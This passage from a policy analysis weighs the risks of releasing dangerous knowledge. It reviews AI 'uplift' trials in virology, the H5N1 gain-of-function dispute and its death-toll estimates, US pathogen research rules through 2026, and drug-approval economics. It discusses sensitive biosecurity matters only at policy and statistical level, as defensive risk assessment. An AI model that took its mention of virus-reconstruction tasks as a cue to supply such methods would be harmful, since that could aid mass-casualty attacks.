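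Researchers have since moved from checking arguments to running experiments. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies including a classroom exercise in which chatbots supplied relevant information, but which had no control group working without them. In another, a 2024 experiment with 15 teams playing attackers, access to AI and the web gave no significant advantage over the web alone. Researchers call this advantage "uplift", an estimate of how much a model improves someone's performance. Estimating the added risk also requires considering who would attempt an attack and what else they would need.

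The baseline has also changed since Kapoor and colleagues wrote. A natural comparison then was with web search or a closed model, but a developer can now compare its model with open weights that are already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. The company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon, using either a pre-release version of Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model. It hid the models' identities from participants and used a rubric of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody did laboratory work, and the company describes the study as not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence about Beam.

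Using the latest open model as the baseline is correct for a single decision, because nobody can recall its weights. But it can hide a gradual rise in risk, as in Hammer's example of the towns. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 0.05 percentage points to the existing risk, the total increase is 0.5 percentage points. A reviewer can partly address this by comparing the release both with current substitutes and with those available on a fixed earlier date.

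### A laboratory trial of AI help

The best evidence on how much AI helps untrained people with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet. About half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

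The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. Other measures showed some signs of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

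With only nine successes on the main outcome, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

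Expert judgment would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about its likely results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much AI would help them.

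The trial's numbers apply only to the untrained people in a table like the one above. Even at the top of the interval, an untrained person's chance of success would rise from 0.01% to only about 0.026%. But most of the added risk in that table came from people with training, whom the trial didn't include. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university-level training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices would miss the group that adds most to the danger.

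The trial also can't settle the question for later models, because the answer depends on why novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. If this were the whole explanation, more accurate models might not help much.

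The other explanation is that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found in the participants' transcripts that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. They report that accuracy has risen with 2026 models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the bad advice is more likely to change as models improve.

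The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker might, however, have more than eight weeks. The researchers warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

No one seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models yet, though Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, someone who worked on the 2025 trial argues that such studies are too slow for commercial release schedules, and proposes running new ones every six months to check whether faster tests are still a good guide. He also thinks that measuring help to experts will need new kinds of trial. In the meantime, developers have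 to make release decisions without trial results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That may have been a sensible precaution, but failing to rule out a risk does not show how large it is.

### Signs of a bad estimate

An estimate of the added danger is of little use unless it includes a baseline of what attackers could do without the release. For example, if a model can explain how to grow a virus, we have to compare it with a textbook, a search engine or an older model to tell how much risk it adds, if any. The baseline also needs a date, because new substitutes keep appearing.

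An estimate that treats all attackers as one group is also suspect. Warren did this when he first restrained *The Progressive* and remarked that he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the ruler of Uganda. He later found that a hydrogen bomb required an industrial base, which Uganda did not have. The article could have mattered to the few governments that had that industry but no working design.

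Finally, some estimates treat a test score as a measure of harm. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the AI group in Hong's trial could use o3 and still did no better on the main outcome. Testing people instead of the model alone doesn't fully solve the problem if the test is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices doing biology tasks on a computer, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the tasks didn't include lab work such as keeping cells alive.

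Even on a written test, people don't get everything they could from a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on a virology test of 22% for experts and 28% for novices with AI, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may be because the models tested alone were newer. The rest is probably due to novices asking the wrong question or not recognising a good answer, which a reviewer who relies on the model's own score will miss.

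## Estimating the size of a catastrophe: the dispute over pathogen research

The expected harm of a release depends on both the added risk of a disaster and its severity, which is hard to estimate when no such disaster has happened. After two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011, scientists tried to estimate the expected deaths from such research. One published estimate went as high as 1.6 million deaths for each year of work in a single laboratory. Another put the chance of an escape so low that the expected deaths were close to zero.

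H5N1 infects few people, mostly through contact with birds, but it kills many of them. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, report 854 recorded human cases by 2016, with a fatality rate of 52%. The rate for the 1918 flu was about 2.5%. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it didn't spread easily from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so.

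### The two H5N1 papers

Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams wanted to identify genetic changes that public health surveillance could watch for. If those changes began to appear in birds, governments might have time to cull flocks or prepare a vaccine. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

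American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the drafts. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes what followed. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details that could help someone misuse the work, though it had no legal power to make them comply. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the lead authors, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice and supported publishing revised versions of both papers in full, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published its paper in May, and *Science* published the other in June.

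Evans and colleagues attribute the reversal to the revisions and to further arguments about public health benefits. They add that the airborne strains were less deadly than natural H5N1, at least in ferrets.

Surveillance teams would have needed the redacted details, so redaction also required a system for deciding who could see them and stopping them from spreading further. In 2016 the board reported that attempts to build such a system for unclassified research had so far failed. Without one, redaction would have removed most of the benefit that the authors claimed for the work. It would also have protected less than the board hoped, because the controversy had already made it widely known that someone could make H5N1 spread between mammals.

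### Accidents and misuse need different restraints

Critics of the H5N1 research worried that a pandemic could start if a laboratory worker caught the virus and infected other people, or if someone used the published method to make a weapon. The first risk comes from doing the work and the second mostly from publishing it, so a restraint that reduces one may not reduce the other.

| Restraint | Effect on accidents | Effect on misuse |
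|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fund the work | Prevents them, unless someone else pays for it | Prevents it, on the same condition |
| Require safer laboratories | Makes them less likely | Little, except that theft becomes harder |
| Redact the method | Little at the original laboratory | Makes it harder, if readers can't work out what is missing |

By the time the advisory board saw the drafts, both teams had finished the experiments and had the viruses in their laboratories. Even a complete ban on publication would not have undone the accident risk they had already taken.

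Publication can still lead to accidents, because other laboratories may repeat or extend the work. If five of them each spend two years on it, they add ten laboratory-years of risk, possibly more than the original study did. A reviewer deciding whether to publish should count those accidents as well as any misuse.

The best-known calculations are about accidents, partly because laboratories keep some record of the infections their workers catch, whereas deliberate epidemics have been too rare for anyone to estimate a rate.

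### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby made the first widely cited estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started with American high-containment laboratories that handle "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the federal government regulates. Workers in these laboratories had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic, and by the number of people the pandemic would kill. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected an error in the final product, and the table uses the corrected figures.

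| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | About 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million |

The high estimate of expected deaths is 800 times the low one. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10 in the chance of spread and about 80 in the death toll, mostly because they assume different shares of infected people would die. In a world of seven billion people, a virus that infected 38% of them and killed 60% of those infected would cause 1.6 billion deaths, while one that infected 30% and killed 1% of those infected would cause about 21 million.

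Evidence about the fatality rate was poor. The 52% rate among recorded H5N1 cases is probably too high, since people with mild infections are less likely to see a doctor and be counted. A strain that spreads well might also be less lethal than the natural virus. But even the 1918 flu's fatality rate of 2.5% would mean about 52 million deaths if 30% of the world caught the virus, so the low estimate isn't an extreme assumption.

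A small annual risk adds up across many laboratories and years. At the low rate of 0.01% a year for each laboratory, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1% chance of causing a pandemic. At the high rate, they would have about a 10% chance. Lipsitch and Galvani argue on similar grounds in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that even a moderate-sized programme would put many lives at risk.

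### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier thought these figures had little relevance to his own laboratory. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he described safeguards that many of the laboratories in the American data lacked. His staff worked in pairs, handled the virus only inside closed cabinets and isolators, wore protective clothing and masks, and had all been vaccinated against H5N1. He also objected that none of the infections in the American data involved a virus. After allowing for each safeguard, he concluded that an infection would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

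That is a yearly chance of at most 1 in 33 billion. Even if every escape caused a pandemic, Fouchier's figure would be more than three million times lower than the low estimate above. Combined with Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, it gives between 0.0006 and 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Nearly all of the gap between the two sides' estimates comes from how likely a worker is to become infected and pass the virus on, so they could have agreed about how many people a pandemic would kill and still disagreed about whether to allow the research.

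Fouchier was right that a well-protected laboratory should be safer than the average one. A funder considering a single proposal should take this into account, but a funder writing a rule for every laboratory should not assume they are all as safe as the best one.

His point about viruses is weaker. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered with a standard statistical rule that if nobody sees an event in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the true infection rate could be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. With fewer years of virus work, the upper limit would be higher. They also cited accidental infections at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom,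 Russia and Taiwan, and argued that laboratories often fail to report infections.

A bigger problem with Fouchier's figure is that multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together assumes they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one time in 10,000 somebody makes a mistake that defeats all three, the true risk is about 100 times higher.

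A mistake of this kind happened in 2014, when American government scientists accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. Anyone who handled the contaminated strain without knowing this would have had no reason to use the precautions meant for H5N1, however good those precautions were.

Fouchier's whole calculation could also be wrong. If we gave his method a 99.9% chance of being right, and otherwise assumed a risk of 0.01% a year, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year. This is still far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, but more than 3,000 times Fouchier's. His figure of 1 in 33 billion is mostly an estimate of the risk if the safeguards worked as described, and the more important uncertainty is whether they would.

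### The Gryphon assessment

The US government commissioned a much larger study from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered its risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. Gryphon found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would infect people, so it relied mainly on relative risk, comparing an altered strain with a natural one at each step between an accident and a pandemic.

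This was a sensible response to poor data, and it can help a funder decide which experiments deserve the most scrutiny. But a relative risk is not enough to decide whether to allow an experiment. Suppose an alteration makes a strain ten times as likely to cause a pandemic as its natural version. If the natural strain's risk is 0.001% per laboratory-year, the alteration adds 0.009 percentage points. If it is 0.1%, the alteration adds 0.9 percentage points. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, the added expected deaths per laboratory-year are 1,800 in the first case and 180,000 in the second. Gryphon's comparison therefore gives no single figure for expected deaths to compare with the other two estimates, and it does not settle the baseline rate that Fouchier and his critics had disputed.

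### Putting the deaths into money

A reviewer can convert these estimates into dollars using the value of a statistical life. The $10 million in the earlier example is close to the figure US agencies used at the time of the dispute.

| Estimate | Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | Value at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1.6 million | $16 trillion |
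| Fouchier's escape rate, with 20 million deaths | 0.0006 | $6,000 |
| Fouchier's escape rate, with 1.6 billion deaths | 0.05 | About $480,000 |

If Fouchier's figures are right, the expected harm adds at most a modest amount to the cost of running a laboratory. His critics' low estimate is so much higher that, to justify the risk, a single laboratory would have to produce benefits each year worth about two-thirds of the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

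The highest figures are hard to interpret. At $10 million each, 1.6 billion deaths would cost $16 quadrillion, about 200 times what the world produced in 2014. The $10 million figure is based on small risks to individuals, which are very different from the loss of a fifth of humanity. It is also an American value, and more than people in poorer countries could pay, though many people would find it worse to value their deaths at less. Expected deaths are therefore probably a more useful measure than dollars, as long as the reviewer can also state the benefits in lives.

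### Why the benefits were harder to estimate

The main benefit claimed for the H5N1 papers was earlier warning of a natural pandemic. A reviewer estimating that benefit has to follow a longer chain of events than one estimating the risk that an infected worker starts a pandemic.

Suppose a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year and would kill 20 million people, for an expected 200,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that the papers give surveillance teams a 20% chance of spotting the danger in time, that governments then act 30% of the time, and that acting prevents 10% of the deaths. Under these hypothetical numbers, the research would save an average of 1,200 lives a year, or 12,000 over ten years.

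Safer research might provide some of this benefit without making a more dangerous virus. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), a review of the ethical arguments, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors want funders to compare the benefits of risky experiments with those of safer approaches. If safer work would save 8,000 of the 12,000 lives, the risky work adds only 4,000. At $10 million per life, those 4,000 lives are worth $40 billion, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of the expected harm is $20 billion per laboratory-year. The risky work would be justified if it took one laboratory-year but not if it took three. Even at one laboratory-year, it would not be justified if governments acted on the warning less than half as often as assumed.

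Nobody has good data for most of these steps. A laboratory can count infected workers, but it can't observe a pandemic that was prevented because someone noticed a mutation. It also can't easily tell whether a vaccine would have arrived as quickly without a particular paper. Gryphon assessed the benefits qualitatively, which made them difficult to compare with a numerical risk.

Scientists disagreed about how to respond to this uncertainty. Epstein describes two groups that formed in 2014. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such assessments are difficult because research often produces unexpected results.

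Dangerous experiments can have unexpected benefits, and a reviewer who leaves these out because they are hard to measure makes the mistake Tribe warned about. But safer research has unexpected benefits too. Such benefits can justify the extra risk only if the dangerous experiments are a better source of them than whatever else the same money could buy, and the argument from surprise gives no reason to expect this.

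### From the 2014 funding pause to the 2024 policy

American policy has tried to address these problems mostly by reviewing research before funding it. In March 2012, shortly after the advisory board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, the government introduced a review of federally funded dual-use research. It covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins. The health department added stricter criteria for H5N1 work in 2013.

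The larger change followed the accidents of 2014. Besides the contaminated flu samples, government laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier. None of these incidents involved research to make a pathogen more dangerous, but they made it harder to assume that the best laboratories rarely made mistakes. In October the White House paused federal funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

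The pause lasted more than three years for research funded by the health department, which adopted a new review framework in December 2017. Under White House guidance from January 2017, reviewers had to find that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question as well. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic.

Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle because it rules out pathogens that someone has only imagined. If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise outside the laboratory, learning how to fight it protects hardly anyone, but an accident could still start a pandemic. The rule is useful when benefits are hard to estimate, because a reviewer can see that the risks outweigh them without quantifying either.

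The 2017 framework seems to have been applied less strictly than it was written. In about seven years, the health department reviewed only four proposals under it. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Unless such errors and double counting explain the difference, most of the research the framework was meant to cover never reached the reviewers.

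In May 2024 the government combined its rules for dual-use research and for enhanced pathogens into one policy. The new policy still required the benefits to justify the risk but dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Epstein objected to the omission. Reviewers now had to rely on their estimate of the benefits, the weakest part of the calculation. Earlier versions had never required those benefits to be specific or likely.

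### The 2025 order and the 2026 rules

President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to a notice on the order that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH would end support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else.

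The U.S. government took more than fourteen months to produce the new policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, or changing which species it infects. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. Research that might meet this definition can be funded only after an independent review body has checked that it doesn't. Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for the campaign group Biosafety Now, that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

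In form, this is closer to the strict rules Sunstein defended for political speech than to case-by-case weighing. The stated reason is that in some clear cases the potential benefits don't outweigh the potential risks. But a footnote to the definition says that reviewers should still weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against its possible harm. A researcher could therefore argue that a project falls outside the ban because its benefits are large, and the rule's strictness will depend on how often reviewers accept this argument.

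The definition also treats probability differently from an expected-harm calculation. Reviewers consider a listed outcome only if experts would expect the research to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of causing it, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. This avoids endless reviews of remote possibilities but, as with Brennan's test for injunctions, a small chance of an enormous disaster may not count.

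The penalties may make researchers more cautious. If a project unexpectedly begins to meet the definition, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report such work. They face no comparable penalty for wrongly abandoning a harmless experiment, so some of the research lost to the policy will probably be work that nobody proposes.

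The ban does not cover research at institutions that take no federal money, and it generally allows purely computational work. The risk it removes therefore depends partly on whether researchers can find other funding. The ban also does little directly to limit publication. Journal editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work, but the policy doesn't require it. Institutions have a firmer duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. If the government used that duty to stop a university from publishing unclassified results, it would probably face the same constitutional objections that Kraemer and Gostin raised about secrecy clauses in grants.

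The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, opposed the policy. It warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. That is a good alternative if Fouchier was roughly right about what safeguards can do. If common mistakes defeat several safeguards at once, better equipment will reduce the risk much less than he expected, and the case for refusing to fund the most dangerous work is stronger.

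The ban's review system was still incomplete in the autumn of 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, kept research flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH set its own requirements. The notice gave agencies until 17 November, 120 days after the policy was issued, to publish guidance, although the policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the flagged research as paused. Some of those projects had been waiting since mid-2025 for a review that is supposed to take about 90 days.

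## Counting the cost of restraint, and the alternative of liability after harm

Holding a project back for review causes losses even if the reviewers eventually approve it. Results arrive late, staff leave, and scientists who were planning similar work may choose another subject. These losses fit into Posner's formula under V, the value of what the public goes without, and E, the error cost, but a reviewer still has to find out how large they are.

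Suppose a reviewer stops a team from publishing a laboratory method for two years. The amounts in the table are hypothetical.

| Cost | Example | Amount | How easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits delayed | A treatment worth $20 million a year arrives two years late | $40 million | Fairly easy if the treatment is close to use |
| Defenders left without a tool | A 1% chance of an outbreak in which the method would have prevented $1 billion of losses | $10 million | Hard |
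| Duplicated work | Three other teams spend $4 million each rediscovering the method | $12 million | Easy, but only afterwards |
| Research never begun | The refusal deters ten other projects, each worth $5 million | $50 million | Very hard |
| Administration | Reviewers' and researchers' time | $1 million | Easy |

The total is $113 million, but a reviewer who counted only the delayed treatment and the administration would get $41 million.

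The largest cost in the example is also the hardest to check, since nobody keeps a list of projects that scientists decided not to start. It is also easy to exaggerate, because a scientist who avoids one subject will usually work on another, and the loss is only the difference in value between the two. If each of the ten abandoned projects is replaced by one worth $4 million, the loss falls from $50 million to $10 million.

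Losses to defenders matter most when the restraint applies to a tool for finding or repairing weaknesses. Defenders suffered such losses when the United States suspended two AI models in June 2026.

The table has no entry for the power that a restriction gives to those who still have access. If a company with privileged access to a restricted tool wins $30 million of contracts from its rivals, its gain and their losses cancel out in the dollar total, so the analysis shows no cost. But the company now has a reason to lobby against giving its rivals access, so the restriction may outlast the danger.

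### What the 1962 drug rules cost

A change in the law can show how much research a restraint deters in total, even if nobody can list the projects it prevented. The best-measured case is American drug approval. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it was safe. Congress then also required companies to prove that a new drug worked, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

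In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors to estimate how many they would have introduced under the old rules. His estimate was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

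A comparison with Britain broadly supports Peltzman's estimate. American drug introductions fell 54% relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times the British number to 0.52 times, while his model implied a fall of 66% over the same later years. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold drugs in America and might drop a drug altogether if it was too expensive to get approved there.

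Peltzman then estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Each year's new drugs provided $51.9 million of surplus annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. He treated the $42 million difference as permanent and discounted it at 10% a year, which gave a loss of $420 million for every year the rules were in force. A second method, based on the higher cost of developing each drug, gave $523 million.

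Peltzman weighed this loss against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If many of the drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, their market share should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them. But new chemical entities introduced in 1960–62 had an average market share of 8.3% after one year and the same share after four. He put the waste at only $0.4 million in the first year. His final estimate was a net loss of about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, though he asked readers to treat it as an order of magnitude.

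Peltzman's weakest assumption is that four years of use reveals whether a drug works. When patients recover, their doctor often can't tell whether they would have recovered anyway, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If doctors kept prescribing useless drugs, sales would stay steady and the waste would go undetected. Peltzman also checked his result against the choices of hospitals and expert panels, which supported it, but this check is useful only if the hospitals and panels had better evidence than ordinary doctors.

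The study also left out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a separate work. This omission could reverse the result. Without discounting, preventing one $4 billion disaster every ten years would offset a net loss of $400 million a year. Birth defects caused by thalidomide in Europe helped get the law passed, but the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old rules, so the new law should be credited only with the protection it added.

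McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in the same journal. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive says that attempts to settle whether the FDA was too strict met an "exceedingly chilly reception" in the policy community. The more recent *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests how harmful a normal delay would have been during a pandemic.

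### How strict should approval be?

Peltzman asked whether one set of rules was worth having, while Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict approval should be for each disease. A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual standard limits the chance of the first mistake to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues instead looked for the trial design that minimises the expected harm from both mistakes and from the trial itself.

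The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gives the calculation. If a drug is equally likely to work or not, the expected cost is

½(αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½(βNc₂ + γnNc₂)

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting an effective one. N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number in each half of the trial. c₁ is the harm per patient from a useless drug's side effects and c₂ the harm per patient from the disease, on a scale where 1 is as bad as death. The last term is the harm from making everyone wait for a larger trial, with γ set at 0.00004.

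For pancreatic cancer, N is about 22,670, c₁ is 0.07 and c₂ is 0.71. The table compares a conventional trial that has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug with the trial that minimises the expected loss. The losses are rounded, and one unit is as bad as one death.

| | Conventional trial | Lowest-cost trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting an effective drug | 10% | 1.2% |
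| Expected loss from useless drugs approved | 20 | 220 |
| Expected loss from effective drugs rejected | 800 | 100 |
| Expected loss during the trial | 480 | 370 |
| Total | 1,300 | 690 |

The looser standard approves useless drugs about 11 times as often but nearly halves the expected loss, because the disease is much worse than the side effects. The published version gives a best threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it gives 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual 2.5% is too lenient.

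These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would give a threshold of about 4% for pancreatic cancer, not far from the usual standard. Reviewers of research face the same problem, because even with good estimates of how bad each kind of mistake is, the right degree of strictness depends on how many submissions are dangerous, and nobody has a reliable count.

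Regulators have been slow to adopt this approach. Montazerhodjat and Lo noted that the FDA had four faster routes for drugs against serious conditions, but that the published descriptions didn't mention a different statistical threshold. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach proposed in the agency's recent draft guidance still calibrates Bayesian trials to the chance of approving a useless drug.

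### Victims of delay, and the limits of the drug parallel

Suppose a new drug would reduce deaths from a disease from 20,000 a year to 19,000. A year's delay would mean 1,000 more deaths, but none of the 20,000 bereaved families could tell whether the drug would have helped. If the drug instead killed 50 people through a rare side effect, doctors might be able to name each of them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, describes the victims of delay as filling an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious because it is blamed only for deaths caused by drugs it approves. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that also favours lighter regulation, makes a similar argument about fear of blame.

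This explains why an official might be too cautious, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The prostate cancer result suggests that the same agency can be too lenient. Companies also have a strong financial reason to complain about delays, and patients can campaign for a drug they have heard of. Fewer people usually push for the release of a research paper, since nobody yet knows which patients it would help. But the harm from a paper can also be hard to trace. Everyone would notice an epidemic, but investigators might never learn what the attacker had read.

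Drug regulation is a good parallel for the losses from delay but a much worse one for the harms of release. A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, and a dying patient can reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of recovery. A published method for making a pathogen harms people who never agreed to the risk and may get nothing from the research. Peltzman's approach, which inferred a drug's value from what its users would pay, therefore doesn't work here, because what a laboratory would pay for a method doesn't measure the losses of strangers.

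The harm from a bad drug is also limited by the number of people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it when reports of injuries arrive. But a single reader might use a published method to cause a pandemic, and nobody can withdraw the method once people have read it. The high error rate that is best for approving pancreatic cancer drugs therefore doesn't justify equally lax standards for publishing research on pathogens.

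### Could liability do better?

If reviewers make so many costly mistakes, a government could instead let people release what they like and make them pay for any harm. This is the economic version of the courts' preference for punishment after publication. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

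Liability costs less to administer than prior review, because reviewers have to examine every release, while courts deal only with those that seem to have done harm. If reviewing a paper costs $100,000, reviewing 1,000 papers costs $100 million. If only one of those papers leads to a $5 million lawsuit, liability costs one-twentieth as much to administer.

The result is less clear for knowledge. Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, and scientists about their own experiments. But a government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon, and both kinds of knowledge are relevant to the added risk.

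Ability to pay is a much bigger problem. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell has the firm choose the level of spending on precautions, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

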